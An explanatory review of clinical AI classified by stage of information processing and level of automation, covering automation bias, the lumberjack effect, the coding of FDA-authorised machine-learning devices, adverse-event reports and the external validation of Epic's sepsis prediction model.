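# Clinical AI as decision support and as autonomous decision-maker, by stage of human information processing

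## Stages of information processing and levels of automation

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of caring for patients. Some of it reads scans or estimates risks, some recommends treatments, and a few products set doses or write prescriptions. Many of these systems advise a clinician, who weighs the output against whatever else she knows about the patient and then decides. Others make the decision themselves, and a clinician or a machine acts on it. Advice may not be the safer arrangement, though people commonly assume it is because a human stands between the software and the patient. For example, a program that sorts the day's X-rays is only an aid to the radiologist, but if it puts a sick patient's film at the bottom of the pile, nobody may look at it until the next day. Testing whether advice is safer requires more exact definitions of advising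 and deciding.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed such an account for aircraft, power stations and undersea robots before machine learning reached the clinic.

### Four stages, four types of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes sorting automation by the function the machine takes over. The proposal is based on a simple model of human work, in which a person senses what is going on, interprets it, decides what to do and then acts. Each step has a matching type of automation.

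*Information acquisition* is gathering, sorting or enhancing raw data without interpreting them. *Information analysis* is deriving something new from the data, such as a measurement or a risk score, without making the decision. *Decision selection* is choosing among alternatives, such as whether disease is present or absent, or whether to refer the patient. *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice, such as by delivering a dose or sending a prescription.

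Diagnosis does not fit neatly into one stage. Human-factors researchers often classify it as analysis, because it describes the patient's state, and reserve decision selection for the choice of treatment. But a device whose only function is to report a disease as present or absent is selecting between alternatives, and whoever receives the result may have little left to do except act on it. Diagnosis therefore counts as decision selection in the clinical cases.

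### Ten levels

The stage identifies which part of the work the machine does, but not how much of that part it does or who makes the final decision. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type of automation as the component of human information processing it supports, and the level as the division of control between human and machine.

The idea of levels is the older of the two. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface control vehicles, sensors and mechanical arms under water, and how much of that control they could hand to a computer. Their report is the origin of a ladder of ten levels, which most later writers know in the version that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000. In paraphrase:

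1. The computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
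8. The computer acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for that.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the human.

From level 6 on, the machine acts even if the human does nothing, whereas up to level 5 nothing happens without the human. A busy doctor who ignores the screen therefore blocks treatment at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

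The ladder covers only the later stages of information processing, because every level describes choosing or acting. It has no place for a fully automatic laboratory analyser, which measures the potassium in a blood sample but decides nothing about the patient. A program that lists every suitable antibiotic and leaves the choice to the doctor does reach the decision stage, but only at level 2. Neither machine is clearly more automated, because the analyser has a higher level of automation and the program works at a later stage. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore treat level as a continuum within each of the four types of automation, so one system can have a different level for each type.

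### A patient with suspected pneumonia

Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough, a fever and fast breathing. The doctor has to collect the facts, make sense of them, decide on a diagnosis and a treatment, and give the treatment. Software could help at each of these stages, either by advising the doctor or by acting alone.

| Stage | A tool that only advises | A tool that acts alone |
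|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Suggests a chest X-ray and an oxygen reading, which the doctor may or may not order | Orders the X-ray on arrival and sets its place in the radiologist's queue |
| Information analysis | Outlines a shadow on the lung and proposes a severity score, which the doctor checks | Calculates the score and enters it in the record, where staff use it without checking |
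| Decision selection | Recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia, a hospital bed and an antibiotic, which the doctor accepts or changes | Makes the diagnosis and picks the drug, with no doctor reviewing either |
| Action implementation | Drafts the prescription and waits for a signature | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy, or starts the infusion pump |

A hospital can choose a different level of automation for each stage. It might let software order the X-ray and calculate the score on its own, leave the diagnosis and prescription to the doctor, and have a pump deliver the drug. Or it might let software choose the drug after a doctor has made the diagnosis unaided.

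Now suppose the shadow on the film is fluid from a failing heart and the patient has no infection. If the software has only outlined the shadow, the doctor still has to explain it, and while doing so she may notice the patient's swollen ankles. If the software recommends treatment for pneumonia, she already has an answer and less reason to look at the ankles. If it diagnoses and prescribes alone, the patient gets an antibiotic and the heart failure goes untreated unless someone happens to see the patient for another reason. Automating the early stages also carries risks. If the software at the first stage never orders the X-ray, everyone at later stages works from incomplete facts, however well they reason.

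### Criteria for deciding what to automate

Classifying a design by stage and level does not show whether it is a good one. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on human performance, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. *Designing automation for human use* (online 2010) lists four areas of human performance to examine: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.

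Workload is the mental effort the job takes, and automation does not always lower it. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, states that badly planned automation can add work when people are already busy and remove it when they are already idle. Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the machine and of what is being controlled, which here is the patient. Complacency is watching a reliable machine less closely than its remaining errors warrant. Skill loss is slower. A doctor who has not read an X-ray unaided for five years may read one badly when the software is down.

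The expected harm from an automation failure depends on both reliability and the severity of the error, since it is the probability of the failure multiplied by the harm it does. Software that orders a queue wrongly once in a thousand times makes some patients wait an extra hour. At the same error rate, software that overlooks drug allergies may kill someone. A high level of automation could therefore be reasonable for ordering a queue but reckless for checking allergies.

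The FAA standard turns such considerations into rules for designers. They must keep the user in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. They should provide a way to override the machine unless there is too little time for a human decision. They must test the system both when it works and when it fails. The strictest rule permits automation only where it improves performance without reducing the user's involvement or situation awareness. If automation that improves performance usually reduces awareness, as much of the research below suggests, few ambitious systems could meet that rule.

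### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is closely related to complacency but matters more for clinical software. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a faint shadow on a film that she would have caught without the software. In a *commission error*, the person does something wrong by following the machine's recommendation, as when the doctor in the example gives antibiotics for heart failure.

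Omission errors can arise at any stage, since even a tool that only sorts or highlights leads people to look less carefully at what it ranks low or leaves unmarked. Commission errors require a recommendation to follow, so one would expect them to become more common as the output comes closer to an instruction. Neither can happen when no human reviews the case, but then the machine's own mistakes go uncorrected. The comparison between advisory and autonomous systems therefore depends on whether human reviewers catch more of the machine's errors than it induces in them. Experiments with radiologists reading mammograms and with doctors using language models have tried to count both the errors caught and the errors induced.

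### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled the experiments on this trade-off. They found 18 studies since 1990 that had compared at least two *degrees of automation*, where a higher degree means a higher level, a later stage or both. The tasks came from fields such as aviation and process control. Too few studies reported effect sizes for a standard meta-analysis, so the researchers ranked the designs within each study by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, treating performance differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means that performance was better at every step up in automation, and −1 means that it was worse at every step up.

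More automation improved performance on the main task while the automation worked (average tau +.51, 16 studies), but worsened performance when it failed and people had to take the task back (−.34, nine studies). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−.29, 11 studies). Self-reported workload tended to fall too (−.24, 12 studies), though results varied a good deal between studies and two found a strong rise.

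The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, illustrates it with software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. Surgeons with the more automated version should be faster and more accurate while it works, but their performance should suffer more when it fails or makes an error.

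The most important finding for medicine came from an analysis the researchers added after seeing the main results. It covered the six experiments with designs on either side of the line between information analysis and decision selection. The benefit in routine work rose to +.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown dropped to −.90. The researchers' explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so those who no longer choose lose track of it and are poorly prepared to take over.

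The −.90 should be read with some caution. Only two of the six experiments have a published value for performance after a breakdown, −.82 and −1, so the figure is in effect their average. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Tau measures how consistently performance fell, not how far. The claim about the boundary is plausible and has a sensible mechanism, but it rests on much less evidence than the 18 studies people tend to cite for it.

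The −.34 and the −.90 apply only to failures in which the automation stopped altogether. Clinical software can stop too, but it is more worrying when it keeps running and gives a wrong answer. The meta-analysis classified the errors people make by following such answers as a matter of situation awareness, where the overall result was weaker.

With those reservations, the work gives a prediction that clinical cases can test. When the software is right, clinicians should do better with a tool that selects a decision than with one that only measures or scores. When the software is wrong or unavailable, they should do worse with the tool that selects a decision, and the largest drop in performance should come where automation moves from analysis to decision selection. A program that recommends an antibiotic already selects a decision in this sense, although the doctor can refuse it and people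 would call it advisory. If the prediction holds, tools that only recommend should already carry much of the danger that people associate with autonomous ones.

### Objections and replies

Doctors rarely go through the four stages in order. They may start antibiotics before the X-ray is back, then use the patient's response as evidence about the diagnosis. An experienced doctor may recognise pneumonia on sight and look for confirmation afterwards. David Kaber, who had run several experiments on levels of automation, raised a similar but more general concern, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear plant control rooms, agreed with much of it. They wrote that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, leaving a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. They also wanted research to move away from constrained, artificial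 tasks.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying the model could address some of Kaber's concerns and elaborating it could address others. Teaching slides hosted by NASA show the simplified version, which reduces the four stages to two, assessing "what's going on" and deciding "what do we do?" The boundary between them is the one from the meta-analysis.

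The objection weakens the model less as a way of classifying machines than as a theory of how people think. Software that outputs a drug and a dose performs decision selection no matter when in her reasoning the doctor consults it. Loops may also help explain the lumberjack effect. If having to decide makes a doctor look at the patient again, automating the decision removes that second look.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the other axis, the levels of automation. On the ten-level scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman thinks this view has misled designers for decades, and he cites Sheridan's own surprise at how seriously people took the levels. He instead treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that high levels of both are best for most difficult tasks. One of his examples is the surgical robot,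 a highly automated machine that helps surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

Shneiderman allows exceptions for pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which have to act before any human could. He places them in the corner with high automation and low human control, and asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use to compensate. The FAA rule on overrides also makes an exception for lack of time. Shneiderman sees danger in both excessive automation and excessive human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that the user manual did not mention and that pilots had not been trained to switch off. Excessive human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

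The four-stage model can describe the surgical robot, which has high automation at the fourth stage and very little at the third, where the surgeon chooses what to cut. The criticism is stronger within a single stage. Two programs might both send antibiotic prescriptions without requiring the doctor to approve each one, and so have the same level of automation, while only one lets the doctor set limits in advance, inspect a log and switch the program off. The levels don't capture that difference, which could matter more for safety than the level itself.

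The third dispute is over the evidence. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. They advised designers to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

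Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The automation was software that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, but the failure they faced was a valve that would not close. The software itself kept working, and it would be odd if better software had made crews worse at handling a broken valve. The study measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, when they needed to know what the readings currently were. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. The crews' own ratings of how far they had dropped out of the loop did vary as the lumberjack effect predicts.

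The point about the valve seems decisive against the stronger claim that the experiment refutes the effect, because an experiment in which the automation never failed cannot show how people cope when it does. But the point does not show that the effect holds for real operators in complex settings. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of such operators, and call the application to their work an open issue.

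It is also unclear whether better design removes the problem. The slides hosted by NASA recommend transparency, meaning displays that let the operator see what the automation is doing. The meta-analysis tested for such a benefit and found none, although it describes its studies as too few to rule one out.

Medical studies could, in principle, improve on the simulator study. Clinicians are experts doing complex work, and researchers can show them software output that is wrong for patients whose diagnosis is already known. A fair test would give two comparable groups of clinicians the same cases, show one group a score and the other a recommendation, and measure their performance separately for cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong.

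## Which stages machine-learning medical devices automate

In the United States, software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most such products before they go on sale. The FDA publishes its decisions along with each product's *indications for use*, the part of the label that states what the device is for and how clinicians should use it. These documents show how manufacturers mean to divide the work between clinician and machine. In *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, Lyell, Coiera, Chen and colleagues (2021) read them for devices based on machine learning and classified each device by the four stages of information processing.

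The researchers could not search the FDA's databases for machine learning, so they searched the internet and found 137 candidates. They kept devices that had authorisation by February 2020, used machine learning and helped clinicians with a clinical task. This left 49 devices with 59 authorisations between them. All but eight of the authorisations dated from 2018 or later. Forty-two devices worked on images and seven on signals such as heart tracings. Thirty-five helped with diagnosis and ten with triage, which here means picking out the scans that a specialist should read first.

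### Coding by the highest stage

Each device received one code, for the latest stage it automated. For example, a program might clean up a heart tracing, measure the intervals between beats and report whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. It covers three stages but counts only under decision selection. A program that stops after measuring the intervals counts under information analysis.

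| Highest stage automated | Devices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 4 | SubtleMR reduces noise in MRI scans and sharpens them |
| Information analysis | 14 | IcoBrain measures the volume of brain structures, which helps doctors assess dementia and head injury |
| Decision selection | 29 | Briefcase flags scans with a suspected emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist can read them sooner |
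| Action implementation | 2 | Caption Guidance coaches the person doing a heart ultrasound and captures the image once its quality is good enough |

Decision selection covers a wide range of products. One reports whether a heart tracing shows any of several common conditions, and another assigns a mammogram to a standard grade of breast density. Profound AI only marks spots on a breast scan that suggest cancer. Lyell and colleagues classed it as decision selection rather than analysis because they reasoned that such a mark already contains a decision about whether cancer is present.

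The four devices listed under information acquisition improve images that a scanner has already taken, but do not acquire any themselves. Caption Guidance is listed under action implementation even though it acquires images, because the researchers treated capturing the image as the action. If they had defined the task as diagnosing heart disease, the same capture would have counted as information acquisition. FluoroShield, which controls the X-ray beam during live imaging to reduce the radiation dose, is also listed under action implementation. Under either definition of the task, none of the 49 devices carried out a treatment by itself.

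Coding only the highest stage also discards information, because a device that automates every stage up to and including the decision gets the same code as one that automates the decision alone. The code also doesn't show how much control the clinician keeps, which the researchers recorded on a second scale.

### Three levels of autonomy

The autonomy scale, which borrows from similar scales for self-driving cars, describes how a device and a clinician share a task. With an *assistive device*, their work overlaps because the clinician has to confirm or approve the output. A device that provides *autonomous information* does a separate part of the work. The clinician can use its output without confirming it but still makes the decision. With an *autonomous decision*, the device's output is the decision, and the clinician or the device then acts on it.

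The researchers classed 23 devices as assistive, 12 as providing autonomous information and 14 as providing autonomous decisions. The assistive group included every device that marked suspicious features and five of the six that reported whether a patient had a disease. SubtleMR and IcoBrain provided autonomous information. Most of the devices that provided autonomous decisions were triage software, but the group also included IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease in primary care.

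The study's main finding comes from comparing the two distributions. Of the 29 devices that selected a decision, at most 14 could have been counted as making it autonomously. The other 15 or more produced a decision that, according to their labels, was the clinician's to make. One of these labels includes the sentence "Patient management decisions should not be made solely on the results."

This wording may have several origins. The law may reserve diagnosis for doctors, and manufacturers have an interest in who is liable for mistakes. Most of these devices also reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new detection aid therefore tends to follow its predecessors, many of which used no machine learning. These origins have little to do with accuracy, and the researchers warn that such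 a label doesn't indicate how trustworthy a device is.

An assistive label changes the clinician's job. A radiologist who used to search a scan for tumours now also has to judge the software's marks and decide whether the unmarked areas are clear. Doing that properly can mean reading the same image the software analysed, and then the software saves little time. If she checks less carefully, the software's errors reach the patient. The FDA recognised this risk when it authorised OsteoDetect, an assistive fracture-finding device whose label requires a human check. The agency's decision describes an omission error, in which users rely too heavily on the absence of a mark, do not look closely enough at the image and miss a fracture.

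Better software would only partly solve the problem. More accurate devices make fewer errors, but Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people are also more likely to accept the errors these devices do make. They also point to the lumberjack effect, which, if it holds in medicine, would make automating decision selection more dangerous than automating analysis. Most of the 49 devices automate decision selection.

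The researchers suggest that devices whose results clinicians have to double-check may be less helpful than devices whose output they can act on. This is plausible, at least for tasks the software does well, but a study of regulatory documents cannot test it because the documents do not show how often clinicians caught an error or missed one.

### How reliable is the coding?

Two researchers coded every device independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They measured their initial agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.97 for autonomy but only 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82) for stage.

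The gap probably reflects the kind of judgement each scale requires. A reader can code autonomy by checking the label for an instruction to clinicians to verify the output, but coding the stage means deciding where measurement ends and decision begins. A breast-density grade could plausibly count as either. This boundary is also the one that matters most for the lumberjack effect. The count of 29 is best treated as approximate, though decision selection would still be the largest group if a few devices were reclassified.

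A more serious limitation is that the labels describe intended use, and people in hospitals may use a device differently. The FDA once wrote to healthcare providers because it was concerned that some did not know the purpose of software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain. Most such software is meant to move urgent scans up the queue. A doctor who takes the lack of an alert to mean that the arteries are clear is using a sorting tool to make a diagnosis, and the coding would not reflect this.

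Triage software also shows how much a device's place on the autonomy scale depends on how the task is defined. Briefcase counts as making an autonomous decision because it flags a scan without waiting for anyone's approval. But a radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. The software decides on its own only which scans should be read first. Mistakes in that decision can still harm patients. When the FDA authorised ContaCT, another triage device, it noted that a missed case could delay a patient's treatment and that a false alarm could push other patients down the queue.

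IDx-DR is in the same category as software that flags scans for radiologists, although its result determines whether a primary care patient goes on to see a specialist. A radiologist will eventually read a scan that the software fails to flag, but eye disease that IDx-DR misses may go undetected until the next screening. The count of 14 autonomous decisions therefore does not mean that 14 devices had taken over diagnosis.

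### What goes wrong in use

Three of the same researchers later examined reports of actual problems. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2023) searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device problems, for reports from January 2015 to October 2021. They began with 508 devices that earlier lists described as using AI, and excluded reports if they could not confirm that the device used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices.

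The device was the source of the problem in 93% of the 266 events, and the way people used it in the other 7%. A wrong answer from an algorithm was the main cause of only 25 events. In 82% of events the problem arose earlier, when the device failed to capture data or captured bad data. Many of these failures were mechanical, such as broken parts or a scanner arm that moved without a command. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the events, so the percentages reflect that machine more than clinical AI in general.

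Patients were harmed in 43 events (16%), and another 66% involved a hazard that could have caused harm. More than half of the harms were extra X-ray exposure, often because staff had to repeat a scan. Two reports described deaths. In one, an ultrasound user had changed the manufacturer's settings, and the scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The manufacturer could not confirm the other, an anonymous report about insulin-dosing software.

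Use problems were rare but more often harmful. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems, so harm was about 4.2 times as likely (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In five of the 18, people having a heart attack checked their heart with a home monitor, which showed a normal rhythm. Heart rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, and the monitor was not designed to detect one, but at least one person delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, but it could equally have investigated why users took a normal rhythm to mean a healthy heart.

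The ratio of 4.2 probably overstates the difference. Manufacturers have to report malfunctions that could cause harm even when nobody is hurt, so the database contains many harmless device faults. There is less reason to report misuse that harms no one. Report counts are also a poor guide to how dangerous a product is. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* illustrates this with a blood glucose monitor that had 275 reports from users and others, many of which turned out to describe user mistakes.

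A larger count has the same weakness. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices and found 489 reported events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), all from 36 devices. The other 655 may be very safe, or people may not have noticed or reported their errors.

A system like this is especially likely to miss automation bias. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it has not seen anything malfunction, and she may never learn of the mistake. The 2023 study's results are a good reason to worry about scanners, settings and misunderstood outputs. But the study did not compare events by level of autonomy, so it cannot show whether devices that advise are safer than devices that decide.

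### The list since 2021

The number of authorised devices has grown greatly since devices were coded by stage. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list up to June 2026. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Some entries are new versions of older products, and merging them leaves about 1,195 distinct devices. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries, and 96.2% went through the 510(k) route. The list records permission to sell a product, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use one.

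Nobody appears to have repeated the four-stage coding on this longer list. Later surveys have mostly counted devices by medical specialty and manufacturer, or sorted them by what the AI does. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and separated AI that analyses existing data from AI that generates data, such as an improved image. This category of analysis is much broader than information analysis in the four-stage model, because it includes triage and diagnosis. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, has since adopted the same categories to make its results comparable with the wider market.

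Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, came somewhat closer to a coding by stage. They assigned each of 1,357 FDA listings to one of five functions:

| Function | Share of FDA listings |
|---|---|
| Interpreting images and signals | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction | 28.0% |
| Planning or supporting treatment | 7.7% |
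| Measurement and modelling | 5.7% |
| Managing workflow and information | 1.1% |

These functions do not correspond one-to-one with the stages. Interpreting images includes software that reconstructs a scan, which is information acquisition, and software that detects a tumour, which is decision selection. Treatment planning includes programs that propose a plan and robots that help carry one out. The two coders agreed on 96.3% of listings before discussion, so the function categories are easier to apply than the four stages, but they show less about what the clinician still has to do.

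The mix of stages may have changed. Singh and colleagues found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, and Alshahrani counted 399 entries for scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in. If much of that AI cleans up or reconstructs images, information acquisition may now account for a larger share of devices than four out of 49. Clinicians may not know such software is there, because it comes as part of the scanner, and they can hardly check an output they cannot tell apart from the original image.

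### Other scales of autonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies AI because it publishes the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services. Its *CPT Appendix S* divides AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. As LW Consulting's *AI in healthcare* paraphrases these categories, assistive software identifies relevant information that a clinician must interpret. Augmentative software produces a clinically meaningful output, such as a risk score. Autonomous software independently produces interpretations, recommendations or actions, with varying degrees of oversight.

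An earlier version of the AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* splits the autonomous category into three levels. At Level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a physician has to act to implement them. At Level II, it initiates them but alerts the physician, who can override them. At Level III, it starts managing the patient's condition, and a physician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest this.

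The AMA's autonomous Level I would rank no higher than level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A program that recommends an antibiotic could therefore be "autonomous" for the AMA, while most doctors would call it advice. The AMA also uses "assistive" to describe a kind of output, whereas the 2021 study uses it to describe a clinician's duty to confirm. Software that calculates a risk score for a doctor to verify would be augmentative for the AMA and assistive in the 2021 study.

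The AMA's panel revised the appendix in May 2026. According to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and distinguishes more sharply between assistive and augmentative services. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a policy blog, argues that the three categories are still unstable because they combine several ways of classifying software, and proposes replacing them with neutral classes with mutually exclusive rules. The criticism seems right about the main problem, because assistive and augmentative services differ in what the software produces, which resembles a stage of information processing, while the levels within autonomous depend on who has to act, which resembles a level of automation.

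*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) proposes levels from 0, where the dentist does everything, to 5, where a system examines and treats patients without supervision in a narrow setting. The framework classifies tasks instead of devices, so one product can have a high level for planning and a low one for execution. Coding only a device's highest stage would lose this information. Shujaat acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically.

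Shujaat places the decisive change at Level 3, where software moves from recommending to carrying out tasks, such as a robot guiding a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved. The lumberjack effect implies that the greatest danger would come one stage earlier, when software makes recommendations. Both may be right, because they concern different risks. A robot can injure a patient before anyone intervenes, whereas a recommendation causes harm by changing what the dentist looks for. Shujaat lists automation bias among the risks of Level 2, but that level includes both software that locates landmarks on an X-ray and software that proposes a treatment, so the scale does not separate analysis from decision selection.

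Surgical robots have a similar scale, which researchers have applied to existing products. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, and 6% at Level 3, where the robot performs a task under supervision.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, argue that a single autonomy label hides important differences between systems. They propose to report four things about any system:

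- what its robotic parts can sense, plan or carry out
- what its AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable

They nevertheless add a summary scale of four levels, from low to high autonomy, and place software that pre-screens and triages images at the second lowest. Rowe and colleagues class Briefcase, which is software of this type, as decision support, while the 2021 study classed it as an autonomous decision. All three descriptions are defensible. On the four dimensions, Briefcase has no robotic part, its AI prioritises scans, it sends alerts without anyone's approval, and a radiologist still makes every diagnosis.

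## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A sepsis alert, like software that flags urgent scans, directs a clinician to a patient and leaves the diagnosis to her. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* puts the number of adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at about 1.7 million a year, and cites research in which mortality rose by 4% with every hour's delay in treatment. Treatment begins with fluids and antibiotics. Sepsis is hard to recognise early because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes. Hospitals already record most of the relevant data, so software can check every patient's record around the clock.

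### From medical record to alert

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company developed and tested the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters. That version was a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item it takes from the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

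risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each *x* is an item from the record, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, and each *b* is its weight. The penalty keeps the weights small while the developers fit the model, so that chance patterns in their data have less influence. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. This is information analysis, because the score does not specify what anyone should do in response.

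The hospital then chooses a threshold, and the software sends an alert when a patient's score reaches it. This step is simple to program, but it moves the system to decision selection, because the software now sorts patients into those who need a sepsis check and those who don't. If the hospital only displayed the score in the patient list, the same model would be at an earlier stage. Thresholds vary between hospitals, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found evaluations that used 5, 6 and 8. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

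After the alert, the staff examine the patient, order blood cultures and a lactate test, decide whether she has sepsis and give the antibiotics. The alert is at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests one alternative and nothing happens unless a human acts.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, according to 2 Minute Medicine's summary of the study.

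The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how well the score ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported.

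The AUC covers all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. At the threshold in the study, the model's *sensitivity* was 33%, meaning that it flagged a third of the stays with sepsis. Its *specificity* was 83%, so it correctly left alone 83% of the stays without sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later survey of sepsis research, lists these figures along with a *positive predictive value* of 12%, which is the share of flagged stays that really involved sepsis. Applied to the 38,455 stays, the percentages give approximately these numbers:

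| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 842 | 6,104 | 6,946 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,799 | 31,509 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software therefore flagged about 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess 6,946 ÷ 842, or about eight, flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts also added little information. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before any alert, rose to 12% with an alert, and fell only to 5.4% without one. A nurse who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been making an omission error, because it barely lowered the patient's risk.

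Eight is a low estimate of the workload because it counts each hospital stay once. A patient whose score remains high for two days can trigger many alerts unless the hospital silences the repeats.

Epic's and Michigan's results differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. The timing matters because even a correct alert is useless if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

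*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it could use the whole record. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The commentary concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion rather than patients' physiology. That conclusion probably doesn't hold for every hospital, but the first version did use antibiotic orders as a predictor, and such a model can score well by detecting that a doctor is already treating an infection.

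The meta-analysis of Epic tools pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), so Michigan's result was not an outlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across hospitals from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform in any particular hospital.

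### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 still had the original.

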